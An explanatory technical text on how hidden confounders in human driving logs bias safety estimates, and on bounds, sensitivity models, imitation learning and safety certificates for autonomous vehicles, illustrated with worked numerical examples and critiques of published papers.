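Without a believable mediator, instrument or pair of proxies, an engineer cannot compute how safe an action would be in deployment. The engineer can still use the log to rule out some answers, because it records what happened whenever drivers took the action. Known sensor errors narrowed the possible answers for the indicator light in a similar way, but the simplest bounds don't require knowing anything about the sensors.

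### Filling in the moments nobody tried

Take all the recorded moments in state X, and imagine a controller that takes action A in every one of them. In a share π_b(A | X) of those moments the driver took A anyway, so the log already holds the result. In the remaining moments the driver did something else, and A might have been safe every time or never. The safe rate in deployment therefore lies between two limits:

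π_b(A | X) · P(safe | X, A) ≤ P(safe | X, do(A)) ≤ π_b(A | X) · P(safe | X, A) + 1 − π_b(A | X)

Ruan and colleagues adapt these limits from work the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. On the road that is slick half the time, drivers kept their speed in 250 of 1,000 moments, always safely. They slowed down in the other 750, safely in 725 of them. It is unknown whether keeping speed would have been safe in those 750 moments, or whether slowing down would have been safe in the first 250.

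| Action | Logged safe rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | True rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Slow down | 0.967 | 0.725 | 0.975 | 0.95 |

The lower bounds rank the actions correctly, unlike the logged rates, so a controller that picks the action with the highest lower bound slows down. But neither action would qualify if the safety target were 0.99, and slowing down would certainly miss that target because its upper bound is 0.975.

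The gap between the bounds equals the share of moments in which drivers did something else, and a larger log does not shrink it. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, call such bounds too conservative to show whether one action is better than another. With two actions this is always true, because the two gaps add up to 1 and the difference between the safe rates can lie anywhere in a range of width 1 that always includes zero. Here, keeping speed could be anything from 72.5 percentage points worse than slowing down to 27.5 points better.

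Choosing the action with the highest lower bound gave the right answer on this road partly by luck. This worst-case rule guarantees a minimum level of safety, but it can still select the more dangerous action. An action's lower bound is the share of all moments in which drivers took that action and stayed safe, so it tends to be higher for actions drivers take often. In the earlier example with unrecorded debris, drivers kept speed safely in 800 of 1,000 moments and braked hard safely in 180, which gives lower bounds of 0.80 and 0.18. A controller that follows the rule therefore keeps its speed, although braking is truly safe 98% of the time and keeping speed only 90%.

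The same arithmetic explains why a confounded log never guarantees a match with the expert, as Ruan and colleagues proved. The drivers' safe rate is 0.25 + 0.725 = 0.975, the sum of the two lower bounds. In the worst case, the safe rate of a controller that mixes the actions is a weighted average of those bounds, which is at most 0.725.

### Limiting how much the hidden variable matters

Some assumption has to narrow the bounds. A sensitivity model assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden variable influences drivers' choices, without saying what the variable is. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, state the limit in terms of odds, the probability of taking an action divided by the probability of not taking it:

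1/Γ ≤ [π_b(A | X, W) / (1 − π_b(A | X, W))] / [π_b(A | X) / (1 − π_b(A | X))] ≤ Γ

The factor Γ is at least 1. If it is 1, the hidden variable does not influence the choice and the logged rates are correct. As Γ grows without limit, the model's bounds approach the no-assumption bounds.

To see what a given factor does, suppose drivers keep speed in half of dry moments and a tenth of slick ones. Each logged case of keeping speed on a slick road then stands for ten slick moments, because drivers slowed down in the other nine. In general, an entry stands for 1/π_b(A | X, W) moments. An analyst who doesn't know W cannot calculate this number, but the factor confines it to the range from

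1 + (1/π_b(A | X) − 1)/Γ to 1 + Γ · (1/π_b(A | X) − 1)

Drivers keep speed in 30% of all moments here, so the overall odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. On a slick road the odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is smaller by a factor of 3.86. With Γ = 3.86, each entry stands for between 1.6 and 10 moments. A log of 10,000 moments contains 450 crashes at kept speed, which could stand for anything from 722 to 4,500 crashes if every car kept its speed. The safe rate is therefore between 0.55 and 0.928. Repeating the calculation for other factors, and requiring the entries for each action to stand for 10,000 moments in total, gives these ranges:

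| Γ | Safe rate, keep speed | Safe rate, slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.745–0.903 | 0.954–0.970 |
| 3.86 | 0.550–0.928 | 0.934–0.972 |
| 10 | 0.315–0.945 | 0.868–0.974 |
| No limit | 0.255–0.955 | 0.675–0.975 |
| True rate | 0.550 | 0.950 |

An analyst who assumed a factor Γ of 2 would get two narrow ranges, neither containing the true value. At 3.86, both ranges contain the true value and they don't overlap, so the analyst can conclude that slowing down is safer. This conclusion holds until Γ reaches about 4.2, where the ranges meet. Namkoong and colleagues call the factor at which a conclusion stops holding its design sensitivity. Reporting it lets readers judge whether a hidden variable could plausibly be that influential.

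Factors from different papers are not interchangeable because the papers define them differently. Kallus and Zhou compare the odds under one hidden condition with the overall odds, while Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds under any two hidden conditions. The drivers in this example have even odds on dry roads and odds of 1 to 9 on slick ones, so their factor is 3.86 by the first definition and 9 by the second.

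### Careful drivers have no finite factor

In the original road example, drivers never kept speed on a slick surface, so their odds of doing so were zero. No finite Γ can turn overall odds of one third into zero. The required Γ rises steeply as drivers keep speed on slick surfaces less often. It would be 1.8 if they kept speed in 25% of slick moments, 17 at 2%, and 334 at 0.1%.

Choosing a large Γ as a precaution doesn't help. Any finite Γ implies overlap, so if some hidden condition made keeping speed dangerous, a sufficiently large log would contain crashes in which the driver kept speed. The log contains no such crashes to give extra weight to, so the calculation puts the safe rate at exactly 1.00 whether Γ is 2 or 2,000, although the true rate is 0.55.

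The false conclusion that keeping speed is the safer action would therefore have an infinite design sensitivity. A cruder calculation, which doesn't require the entries to stand for the right total number of moments, gives a lower bound of 0.25 + 0.75/Γ. When Γ is 3, this bound is 0.50, which happens to be below the true rate. The refined method is more misleading because it relies more heavily on a false assumption.

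Before applying a sensitivity model, an engineer has to consider whether drivers ever took the action under the conditions that make it dangerous, which can't be determined from the log. If drivers may never have done so, only the no-assumption bounds remain valid, because they don't require overlap.

### Bounds over a whole trip

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data that another policy produced. Over many decisions, uncertainty about each one compounds. Suppose a controller drives the original road ten times, with the surface drawn anew each time, and always slows down. Without any assumptions, the probability of getting through safely is between 0.725 and 0.975 for one drive, and so between 0.04 and 0.78 for all ten. The true probability for all ten is 0.60. With the less careful drivers and a factor of 3.86, the range for all ten is 0.50 to 0.75. This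 range is much more useful, but it depends on the factor being right at every step.

When the hidden condition lasts for the whole trip, a small influence on each choice can produce a large error. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which a hidden coin flip alone decides the outcome, so the actions have no effect. Suppose half of all trips are dry and end safely, half are icy and end in a crash, and nothing the driver does changes this. Drivers keep speed at 59% of bends on dry trips and 41% on icy ones, which is a factor of 2 by Namkoong and colleagues' definition. Of the trips on which the driver kept speed at one bend, 59% end safely. For ten bends in a row the figure is 97%, so always keeping speed looks like an excellent policy.

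They conclude that such estimates are almost always open to question if a hidden variable can influence every decision. Their method assumes that it influences only one decision, at a known time. They have hospitals in mind, where doctors may rely on an unrecorded impression when a patient arrives and follow standard protocols after that. A driver who glimpses a child's feet under a bus might be a similar case if the car's sensors soon detect the child too, but ice on a long trip would not be, because it can influence the driver's decisions throughout.

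Namkoong and colleagues tested their method on a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with up to five treatment decisions per patient. They compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, and giving them was better. A hidden variable that favoured recovery raised the simulated doctors' chance of giving antibiotics from 31% to 69%, a factor of 5 in the odds. The method's bounds supported the correct choice up to an assumed factor of 5.6. A naive bound, which multiplies or divides the whole estimate by the factor, supported it only up to 1.75, too low to cover the actual factor of 5.

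Bounds can also cast doubt on a conclusion. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, the standard estimate favoured a policy that was actually worse. With an assumed factor of 2, the bounds showed that confounding alone could explain the policy's apparent advantage. The method needs short tasks, because overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps even in these simulations. Namkoong and colleagues say that extending the method to several confounded decisions would require a new approach.

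Kallus and Zhou study tasks that go on indefinitely. They warn that letting past actions change a hidden variable could require "exponentially conservative" bounds, and they assume this does not happen. Braking on a long descent would violate that assumption because it heats the brakes, so their unrecorded temperature depends on the driver's earlier actions.

Their method also looks for a single set of driver probabilities instead of assuming the worst case separately at each step. The set must respect the factor and be consistent with how often each state follows another in the log. The bounds include only the policy values that some such set allows. In a two-state test, the simulated decision-maker took an action 25% of the time under one hidden condition and 75% under the other, which is a factor of 3. The bounds contained the true value of 1.5 once the assumed factor reached 3.

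In another test, a program crossed a nine-square grid with a hidden wind, and the bounds stabilized as the log grew from 250 to 10,000 steps. A driving log has far more than nine states. Kallus and Zhou's exact calculation grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, and their practical version is an approximation. They left infinite state spaces, which include continuous speeds and distances, to future work.

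### Imitation as a game against the worst case

Ruan and colleagues use the no-assumption bounds to train a controller. They consider the cases in which the hidden variable influences only the next state or only the reward, because no guarantee is possible when it influences both.

In the first, the hidden variable influences the driver's action and the reward but not the next state. The log then gives the right probabilities for where the car goes but not for how good that is. Training becomes a game in which one player chooses the controller's policy and an opponent chooses the reward function, within what the log and the engineer's assumptions allow. The opponent tries to make the expert beat the controller by as much as possible. The value of the game is

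ν = min_π max_r Σ_{X,A} r(X, A) · π_b(A | X) · [ρ(X) − π(A | X) · ρ_π(X)]

Here r(X, A) is the average reward for the logged actions, and ρ(X) and ρ_π(X) measure how often the expert and the controller visit each state, with later visits counting less. The factor π_b(A | X) comes from the lower bound, which includes only the part of the controller's reward that the log guarantees. If ν is zero or less, the controller does at least as well as the expert in every world consistent with the log.

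That condition is hard to meet. For a single decision with rewards that are never negative, the bracket can't fall below zero, because the controller and the expert face the same states equally often. The game can then reach zero only if the controller always takes the one action that ever earned a reward. In longer tasks, the controller can also compensate by visiting rewarding states more often than the expert did.

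To solve the game, Ruan and colleagues modify GAIL, which trains a second network to distinguish the controller's behaviour from the expert's. They multiply the signal from the controller's actions by π_b(A | X), so the signal is weak for actions the expert rarely took.

In the second case, the hidden variable influences the action and the next state but not the reward. The opponent now also chooses the transition probabilities. It gives every next state the lowest probability that the bounds allow, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst state. The controller trains with these pessimistic probabilities. On the original road, keeping speed would then lead to failure 75% of the time, and slowing down would lead to failure 27.5% of the time.

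The experiments covered all three situations:

- When everything was confounded, Ruan and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with two states and two actions. The imitators earned less than the expert in all of them.
- The driving test used a simulated car following another, with a hidden variable such as a slippery road that affected the reward. The modified method consistently earned more than behaviour cloning and ordinary GAIL over 100 test drives.
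- For confounded transitions, they used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The modified method again did best, and the two standard ones failed to match the doctors.

The driving test assumes that the slipperiness of the road does not affect the next recorded state. Real ice changes how quickly a car slows, as it does in Jing and Nakahira's simulation, and speed is part of the recorded state. If ice also affects the reward in ways the recorded state does not capture, the problem belongs to the fully confounded case. The hospital result has a different weakness, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the patients under the learned policy.

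### Optimistic bounds as a training aid

Upper bounds can also help train a controller. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, calculate the highest long-run reward from each state that is consistent with a confounded log. Wherever the logged driver took a different action from the one being evaluated, they assume the highest possible reward followed by the best possible state. A controller training in a simulator then receives a bonus for moving towards states with higher bounds. Because of its form, the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, although an overly high bound can slow learning.

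They tested this on simulated robots with parts of their state hidden, in 18 combinations of task and missing information. Their controller's average score was 1.29 times that of one trained without the bonus, but the median was 1.09. A hopping robot that could not sense its thigh angle scored 2,762 with the bonus and 1,450 without it. When it could not sense four angles, the scores were 305 and 304. A controller with memory had a higher average, 1.93, but a lower median, 0.89, because it did very well on a few tasks and badly on many others.

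These bounds are unsuitable for choosing actions on a real road. The upper bound is 1.00 for keeping speed and 0.975 for slowing down, so an optimistic controller would keep its speed.

The paper also notes that such bounds are hard to apply to steering or pedal pressure. When actions are continuous, the probability of any exact action is zero, so the no-assumption bounds run from 0 to 1. Juliani and colleagues substitute probability densities and make other approximations, so their theorem no longer guarantees that the computed value is an upper bound. An engineer could instead group similar actions, such as all braking between 2 and 3 metres per second squared, but the bounds would then apply to the mix of actions drivers took within that group, and gentler and harder braking within it may differ in risk.

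### Is the worst case too cautious to drive by?

One objection is that a controller assuming the worst about every untried action could never merge into traffic. The numbers for the original road support this objection, because no action is acceptable if the required safe rate is above 0.725. The controller still has to do something, and stopping is also an action that must meet the required rate. If drivers stop in one motorway moment in a thousand, the lower bound on the safe rate of stopping is at most 0.001.

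So the rule is cautious about rare actions, including emergency ones, but not about common ones. A passenger wouldn't recognise this as caution, and it makes the rule a poor guide in emergencies, where the best action may be one that drivers seldom take.

One objection to such a wide range is that its worst case is often physically absurd. For slowing down to be safe only 72.5% of the time, it would have to cause a crash in every moment when drivers safely kept their speed. An engineer might rule this out by assuming that slowing down never causes a crash that keeping speed would have avoided. The 250 moments of safe driving at speed would then have been safe at lower speed too, and the lower bound would rise from 0.725 to 0.975, the same as the upper bound. But the true rate is 0.95, which the original range included and the new figure misses. The assumption is wrong because, in this example,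 slowing down on a dry road causes a crash one time in ten, as it might if drivers behind followed too closely.

Another reply is to use the bounds as Kallus and Zhou recommend, to inform further investigation, more data collection or a randomised trial, but not to replace any of these. A wide range in a particular state, such as overtaking on a certain kind of bend, shows an engineer that the log provides little information there. This use seems the easiest to defend for driving, since it doesn't require a controller to act on the bounds.

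### Who could set the sensitivity factor

Namkoong and colleagues say that experts should choose the factor, for example by consulting the doctors who make the decisions. For driving, this would mean asking drivers and instructors how much a slippery road changes what they do. But people describe rules better than frequencies. A driver who says "I never overtake on ice" has given an infinite factor, and if the statement is true, no sensitivity model applies.

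Measurements would be better evidence. A company could fit friction sensors to a few cars and compare how often drivers keep speed on dry and slick roads when the recorded state is the same. Suppose drivers kept speed in half of the dry moments and in none of 200 slick ones. With 95% confidence, the true share on slick roads would be below about 1.5%. If slick and dry moments were equally common, the factor would be at least 23 by Kallus and Zhou's definition, but the study would set no upper limit on it.

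An engineer could also hide a recorded variable, such as rain, and calculate how much it shifts drivers' odds of taking an action. This would give a sensible reference point for an unrecorded variable of similar importance, though the unrecorded one could have more influence. Since a smaller factor makes a product look safer, the developer should not be the only one to choose it. A regulator or independent assessor could require the design sensitivity for each safety claim, along with evidence that drivers sometimes took the action under the dangerous condition. Without that evidence, false conclusions would look most robust in logs from the most careful drivers, because those drivers avoid the action when it is dangerous.

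## Safety certificates computed from confounded logs

A moving car has to accept or reject each proposed action within a fraction of a second. Engineers often leave that decision to a safety filter, a program that sits between the controller and the car's pedals and steering. The filter applies a safety certificate, a test of each action that guarantees a stated probability of staying safe if every action passes. It lets passing actions through and replaces any other with the closest one that passes. The filter has to predict what each action will lead to, and predictions computed from a confounded log can be wrong.

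### Barrier functions

Many certificates use a control barrier function, h(X), which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a car approaching a stopped lorry, h could be the gap minus the distance the car needs to stop. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so a gap of 40 metres gives h = 15.

The certificate limits how fast the margin h may fall. One simple rule is that h must keep at least 90% of its value at each step. The margin can then shrink from 15 metres to 13.5 and then to 12.15, but it never drops below zero, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there. Every safe state must also have at least one available action that satisfies the rule, since otherwise the filter would have no permitted action to select.

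When outcomes are uncertain, the test uses an average:

E[h(X') | X, A] ≥ α · h(X) + δ

The constants α and δ set how strict the test is. The average on the left weights h(X') by the probability of each next state, which an engineer can estimate from a log. The average then reflects the conditions in which drivers chose the action. In the simulation by Jing and Nakahira described earlier, gentle braking slows the car by 0.87 units in the log but by only 0.67 for a controller that cannot perceive the surface. A barrier test based on that log would overestimate the effect of gentle braking by about 30%.

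The stopping-distance example has the same weakness. If the road is slippery and the brakes can slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres to stop, and the true value of h is −60. A filter that assumes full grip would still compute h as 15.

### Learning the safe set from good drivers

It is hard to write down a valid barrier function for a complicated system. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn one from examples of safe behaviour instead, and mention a self-driving car with human demonstrations as a practical case. They fit a smooth function with three properties:

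- It is clearly positive at the states the expert visited, apart from those near the edge of the data.
- It is clearly negative at artificial points in a layer around those states, so the data need not include any crashes.
- At every recorded state, the expert's own action passes the barrier test with some margin.

If the data are dense enough and nothing changes too abruptly from one state to the next, the certificate's properties also hold between the recorded points. The expert's action proves that at least one safe action exists.

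This proof assumes that the engineer knows exactly how the state and the action determine what happens next. A hidden variable that affects the outcome would invalidate it. Suppose an expert driving at 20 metres per second on a dry road is 40 metres behind a stopped lorry and brakes in time. That state is added to the safe set because the braking prevented a crash. On ice, the same braking from the same recorded state would end in a crash. Careful experts never get into that position on ice, so nothing in the log contradicts the certificate. Robey and colleagues did not study such a case. They tested their method on a two-dimensional mathematical system and a simulation of two aircraft avoiding each other, with demonstrations from both a program and people.

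*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the assumption by allowing an imperfect model of the dynamics if the engineer can state how large its error may be. It names friction as something that may vary. The certificate then has to hold for the worst dynamics within the stated error. If that range includes ice on which the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, hidden ice no longer invalidates the guarantee, but the car needs a gap of 100 metres at 20 metres per second even on a dry road. The expert's approach at 40 metres would no longer count as safe, because it relied on knowing that the road was dry.

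The guarantee therefore holds only if the error limit is large enough, and a log in which nobody brakes late on ice could lead to a limit that is too small. Lindemann and colleagues, who tested the method with camera images in the CARLA simulator, also assume that the sensor readings determine the state to within another known error. If friction is part of the state, black ice that looks like wet asphalt would break this assumption.

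Researchers are still developing barrier functions for learning from demonstrations, as in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) and *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026).

### What a car may assume about other drivers

A safety certificate's assumptions about other people can also come from demonstrations. A standard worst-case calculation assumes that the driver of a nearby car will try to cause a collision by any physically possible manoeuvre. Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) consider this unrealistic in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*. They use recordings of cars weaving through highway traffic to learn which manoeuvres drivers use to avoid each other, then repeat the calculation with the other driver restricted to those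 manoeuvres.

The overall effect was modest. On a grid of possible situations for two cars, the standard calculation classified 10.9% as unsafe and the learned version 9.8%. The difference matters mostly for cars travelling side by side, which the standard calculation can treat as in danger. Leung and colleagues also applied both versions to collision-free recordings of a Los Angeles highway, and both still gave the most extreme moments a negative safety score.

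The learning step assumes that safe drivers never enter a state from which they could not avoid a collision. Every recorded approach to another car then shows how close a driver can safely get in that state. But the safe distance may also depend on a variable the log omits, such as whether the road is icy. A driver who closes in quickly on a dry road can still brake or swerve in time, while a driver who does the same on ice may be unable to avoid a collision. If most close approaches in the log come from dry roads, the certificate will classify some approaches on ice as safe when the driver can no longer avoid a collision.

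Leung and colleagues did not report a failure of this kind. They say their assurances no longer hold if drivers break the learned constraints, and they suggest a separate detector for unusual events. A detector that receives only the recorded state might not help with ice, because positions and speeds can look normal until a car fails to slow.

### Long-term safety as a value

Jing and Nakahira include the hidden variable in the certificate's design. They use the model behind the logged and deployment formulas given earlier, in which the controller receives only X and the time. They define safety over a whole trip of H steps, because an action that is harmless now can lead to a state where a crash is unavoidable.

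They measure the safety of a trip with a reference policy π, a fixed way of driving that also has no access to W. Let V(X, k) be the probability that the car is safe now and at each of the next k steps if the reference policy drives. Let Q(X, k, A) be the same probability if the car takes action A first and then follows the reference policy. For a safe state with k steps left,

Q(X, k, A) = Σ_X' P(X' | X, do(A)) · V(X', k−1)

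V(X, k) = Σ_A π(A | X) · Q(X, k, A)

V is 0 in every unsafe state, and at the end of the trip it is 1 in every safe state. An engineer who knew the deployment statistics could therefore compute V by working backwards from the end of the trip.

Reinforcement learning has methods for estimating such values from data, but they usually estimate a sum of rewards, and "the car never failed" is not a sum. Jing and Nakahira solve this by making unsafe states absorbing, so that a car that enters one stays there for the rest of the trip. The only reward is 1 point at the end of the trip if the car is in a safe state. That happens only if the car never failed, so the average reward equals the probability of a safe trip.

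The log needs a corresponding change, so a short program replaces every state after the first unsafe one in each trip with a copy of that unsafe state. With a speed limit of 3, recorded speeds of 2, 3, 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4. Any suitable method for confounded data can then estimate Q, and the paper works through the one that uses a recorded mediator.

### At least as safe as the reference policy

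The certificate accepts an action if it is at least as safe as the reference policy's average:

Q(X, k, A) ≥ Σ_a π(a | X) · Q(X, k, a)

Suppose the reference policy chooses equally among three actions whose probabilities of leading to a safe trip are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.82. The average is 0.92, so the first two pass. The filter uses whichever passing action is closest to the one the controller proposed.

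Some action always passes, because the highest of several numbers cannot be below their average. This avoids a common problem with safety filters, which can reach a state where no action meets the condition. But it also means a passing action can be very dangerous. If the three probabilities were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the actions at 0.30 and 0.20 would pass.

The guarantee therefore depends on where the trip starts. Let ε be the risk the engineer is willing to accept. The theorem requires the reference policy's own probability of a safe trip from the starting state X_0 to be above 1 − ε, and every action of the filtered controller to pass the test. Then, for every time t from 0 to H,

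P(safe at every step from t to H | X_0) ≥ 1 − ε

This probability is for a trip on which the filtered controller drives until time t and the reference policy drives from then on. At t = 0, the reference policy drives the whole trip, so the statement only repeats the starting condition. On a ten-step trip, the filtered controller drives the first five steps when t = 5, but the statement covers only the states from time 5 onwards. At t = 10, the filtered controller has driven the whole trip, but the statement covers only the final state.

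The paper's theorem does not state how likely the filtered controller is to complete the whole trip without a failure, but its argument can be extended to show that this probability is at least 1 − ε. The extension uses the probability that the car has not failed so far and would not fail later if the reference policy took over. This probability starts above 1 − ε, and an action that passes the test never lowers it on average. At the end of the trip, the reference policy has nothing left to do, so this is simply the probability that the filtered controller completed the trip without a failure.

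This is an average over all trips from the same start. Some trips will still reach states where every option is bad.

### The test on the slick road

The earlier example of a road that is slick half the time shows how a confounded log affects this test. Suppose the trip lasts one step and the reference policy keeps speed or slows down with equal probability. The calculation below uses the rates given earlier and is not a result in the paper.

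| Values used | Keep speed | Slow down | Reference average | Actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True safe rates | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Slow down only |
| Logged safe rates | 1.00 | 0.967 | 0.983 | Keep speed only |

If the filter used the logged rates, it would block the safer action. A controller that tried to slow down would have to keep speed instead, and its risk of failure would rise from 5% to 45%.

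The log would also distort the check on the starting condition. The reference policy appears to stay safe 98.3% of the time, which would satisfy an engineer who accepts a 2% risk. Its true rate is 75%, which is too low even for an engineer who accepts a 20% risk.

A more cautious reference policy does not correct this. If the policy always slows down, the true values still allow only slowing down, but the logged values now allow both actions. A controller designed to make progress would then keep its speed.

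The reference policy affects the guarantee even when the values are correct. If it chooses at random, a trip of ten such steps, with the surface drawn anew at each step, is safe with probability 0.75 to the power of 10, or about 6%. The theorem would then guarantee only 6%, even for a filtered controller that always slowed down and so had a 60% chance of a safe trip. Using slowing down as the reference would raise the guarantee to 60%, but would also prevent the controller from ever keeping speed.

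With only two actions, this test amounts to determining which is safer. An engineer who had only the no-assumption bounds could not tell which is, and so could not certify either action.

### A simulated road with hidden slipperiness

Jing and Nakahira tested the certificate in their driving simulation of a one-dimensional road. The recorded state is the car's position and speed, both whole numbers. The controller can accelerate by 1 unit, do nothing, or brake by 1, 2 or 3 units. The hidden slipperiness ranges from 0 to 3, and its probabilities depend on the position. Random disturbances also affect the speed. The car is safe if it obeys the speed limit, which is 3 on the first four positions of every ten and 5 on the rest.

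Each trip started from rest and lasted 10 steps, with a risk tolerance of 0.2. The reference policy chose each of the five actions with equal probability. Jing and Nakahira ran 100 simulations of 100 trips each and compared their certificate with a discrete-time barrier function. With both methods, the controller chose the strongest acceleration that passed the test.

They report that their certificate met the required safety level of 0.8, although the controller could not sense the slipperiness. The barrier function did not meet that level, even though every action satisfied the function's condition according to the log.

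### What the comparison can establish

The simulation does not test whether the certificate can be learned from a confounded log, because Jing and Nakahira gave their method an unbiased estimate of Q. They say existing causal methods could supply this estimate, but it already includes the correction for confounding, which a driving engineer would find hardest to obtain.

Small errors in Q could also use up the whole risk tolerance. If each value may be wrong by 0.01, an action that passes could be up to 0.02 less safe than the reference average. Over ten steps, this could lower the probability of a safe trip by 0.2. Adding a safety margin to the test would prevent the loss, but some states might then have no action that passes.

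The comparison also changes both the method and the data, since the new certificate used correct values and the barrier function used logged statistics. Separating the two effects would require running the new certificate with logged values and the barrier function with deployment statistics.

The published settings suggest that the barrier function would have had trouble even with perfect data. Its h lies between −1 and 1, and its condition was

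E[h(X') | X, A] ≥ 0.01 · h(X) − 0.5

This allows the average value of h to be well below zero. For example, suppose a car is at position 6 with a speed of 4, where the limit is 5. At the next step it will be at position 10, where the limit is 3. If the controller accelerates, the car has a 62% chance of breaking that limit. The average value of h is then about −0.29, which is above the required −0.49, so the action passes. The simulated drivers accelerated 1% of the time in this state however slippery it was, so the log gives the right statistics for this action. Confounding alone therefore can't explain the barrier function's failure.

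The published probabilities also imply that a policy choosing uniformly among the five actions would obey the limits for all ten steps with a probability of only about 0.75, below the 0.8 that the theorem requires at the start. This is hard to reconcile with the reported success, because the theorem's probability at time 0 is the reference policy's own probability of obeying the limits. The simulation may have used settings that differ from the published ones.

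The model's main assumption about the world is that W is memoryless. The simulation satisfies this by design, because slipperiness depends only on position, but ice that lasts for a whole trip violates it. Suppose only 5% of trips are slick and the other probabilities stay as in the road example. Keeping speed is then safe 95.5% of the time on average and slowing down 90.5%, so the certificate accepts keeping speed. If the car skids and recovers, the road is almost certainly slick, and keeping speed is safe only 10% of the time. But the certificate will still accept keeping speed if the recorded state has no trace of the skid.

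The theorem is still sound if its conditions hold. The certificate turns correct estimates of long-term risk into a quick test for each action, but it does not produce those estimates.

### When nobody can see the hazard

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), also co-authored by Nakahira, uses a similar certificate for a hazard that is hidden in a different sense. A parked truck blocks an approaching car's view of a crossing, and pedestrians may step out from behind the truck.

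The certificate is computed from simulations rather than from a log of human driving. The researchers specify how often pedestrians appear and how they walk, then simulate many approaches from each combination of position and speed. The car cruises at a steady speed and brakes when a pedestrian becomes visible. The share of approaches without a collision gives Ψ, the estimated probability of staying safe over the next 10 seconds. The researchers store the results in a table so the car can look up its current value without running new simulations.

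The certificate then limits how fast Ψ may change:

dΨ/dt ≥ −0.2 · (Ψ − (1 − ε))

With a target of 0.90, a car with Ψ at 0.85 has to choose an acceleration that raises Ψ by at least 0.01 per second. A car with Ψ at 0.95 may let it fall by up to 0.01 per second. This is more flexible than Jing and Nakahira's test, which never lets the controller reduce safety, even when it is above the target. There may not always be an action that satisfies the condition, in which case the researchers suggest relaxing the settings.

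The certificate was tested in CARLA with 50 trials for each starting point. One comparison method braked briefly whenever the estimated risk was above zero. Another, TransFuser, is a driving program trained on expert demonstrations. Each table entry gives the share of safe trials and the travel time.

| Start | Target | New certificate | Braking at any risk | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m away at 2 m/s | 0.90 | 0.98; 26.9 s | 1.00; 55.5 s | 0.53; 33.8 s |
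| 120 m away at 6 m/s | 0.95 | 0.98; 23.5 s | 0.98; 31.4 s | 0.70; 19.1 s |
| 60 m away at 2 m/s | 0.90 | 1.00; 11.2 s | 0.98; 22.6 s | 0.80; 8.3 s |

The new certificate was about as safe as braking whenever there was any risk, and much faster. But with 50 trials, a result of 0.98 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 0.89, so the middle row does not establish that the certificate met its target of 0.95. The pedestrians in the test also followed the model that the researchers had used to compute Ψ, so the results don't show what would happen if real pedestrians appeared more often or ran. Wang and colleagues suggest that TransFuser did badly because the scene differed from its training data.

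A pedestrian whom no driver can see, like the child behind the bus, is not a confounder, so the certificate needs no correction. Its weak point is the assumed pedestrian model. If an engineer replaced that model with collision rates from a driving log, and some of the recorded drivers could see over the truck, confounding would affect the certificate as it does the one for the slick road.

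## Recording the missing information or learning from the controller's own driving

A safety certificate needs correct estimates of risk, and an engineer can't get them from a confounded log without further assumptions. The engineer can instead collect different data. The log could record the hidden variable W, or it could come from demonstrators who, like the controller, don't perceive W. The controller could also do some of the driving, so that its own actions produce the data.

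### Telling the controller where to turn

Conditional imitation learning, which Codevilla and colleagues introduced in 2018, was an early way of adding information missing from the recorded state. A picture of a junction doesn't show which way the driver means to turn. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, explains that the method removes this ambiguity by giving the controller a navigation command C, such as "turn left". The controller learns π(A | X, C), and a route planner supplies C when the controller drives.

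Since omitting a destination doesn't bias estimates of risk, the command's main benefit is that the controller no longer picks its turns at random.

The command also has to match what the driver intended. In Kieto's own project, the controller received a path of points along the lane instead of a command. Where a lane branches, the program drawing the path takes the first branch on its list, so the path can lead straight ahead when the expert is about to turn left. Kieto calls this a weaker form of conditioning. The controller drove for hours without a collision, but it was alone on the road, so this is no evidence of how it would behave in traffic.

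Inferring the command from what the driver did can cause a different error. Suppose 100 drivers intend to turn left and 10 of them give up because something blocks the turn. If the commands in the log are based on completed manoeuvres, those 10 drivers appear under "straight on". Every example labelled "left" is then a completed turn, so the controller has no examples of giving up when the command is to turn left.

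### Microphones and friction sensors

Horns, sirens and slippery roads matter more for safety than destinations do, because they indicate hazards that also affect the outcome. A microphone could record the sounds, and a program could estimate friction from wheel slip or from how quickly the car slows when it brakes. A clone can use these measurements only if both the cars that collect the log and the car that the controller drives have the sensors. Recordings made before the sensors were installed still lack the cues.

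A sensor doesn't have to be perfect to help, but it has to be good. On the earlier road that is slick half the time, suppose a friction sensor is equally accurate on both surfaces and a clone learns from its readings. The drivers' probabilities then imply these risks:

| Accuracy of the sensor | Clone's risk of failure |
|---|---|
| No sensor | 15% |
| 90% | 7% |
| 95% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 2.5% |

A controller that ignores the sensor and always slows down has a risk of 5%, so the clone needs a sensor that is about 95% accurate to do better.

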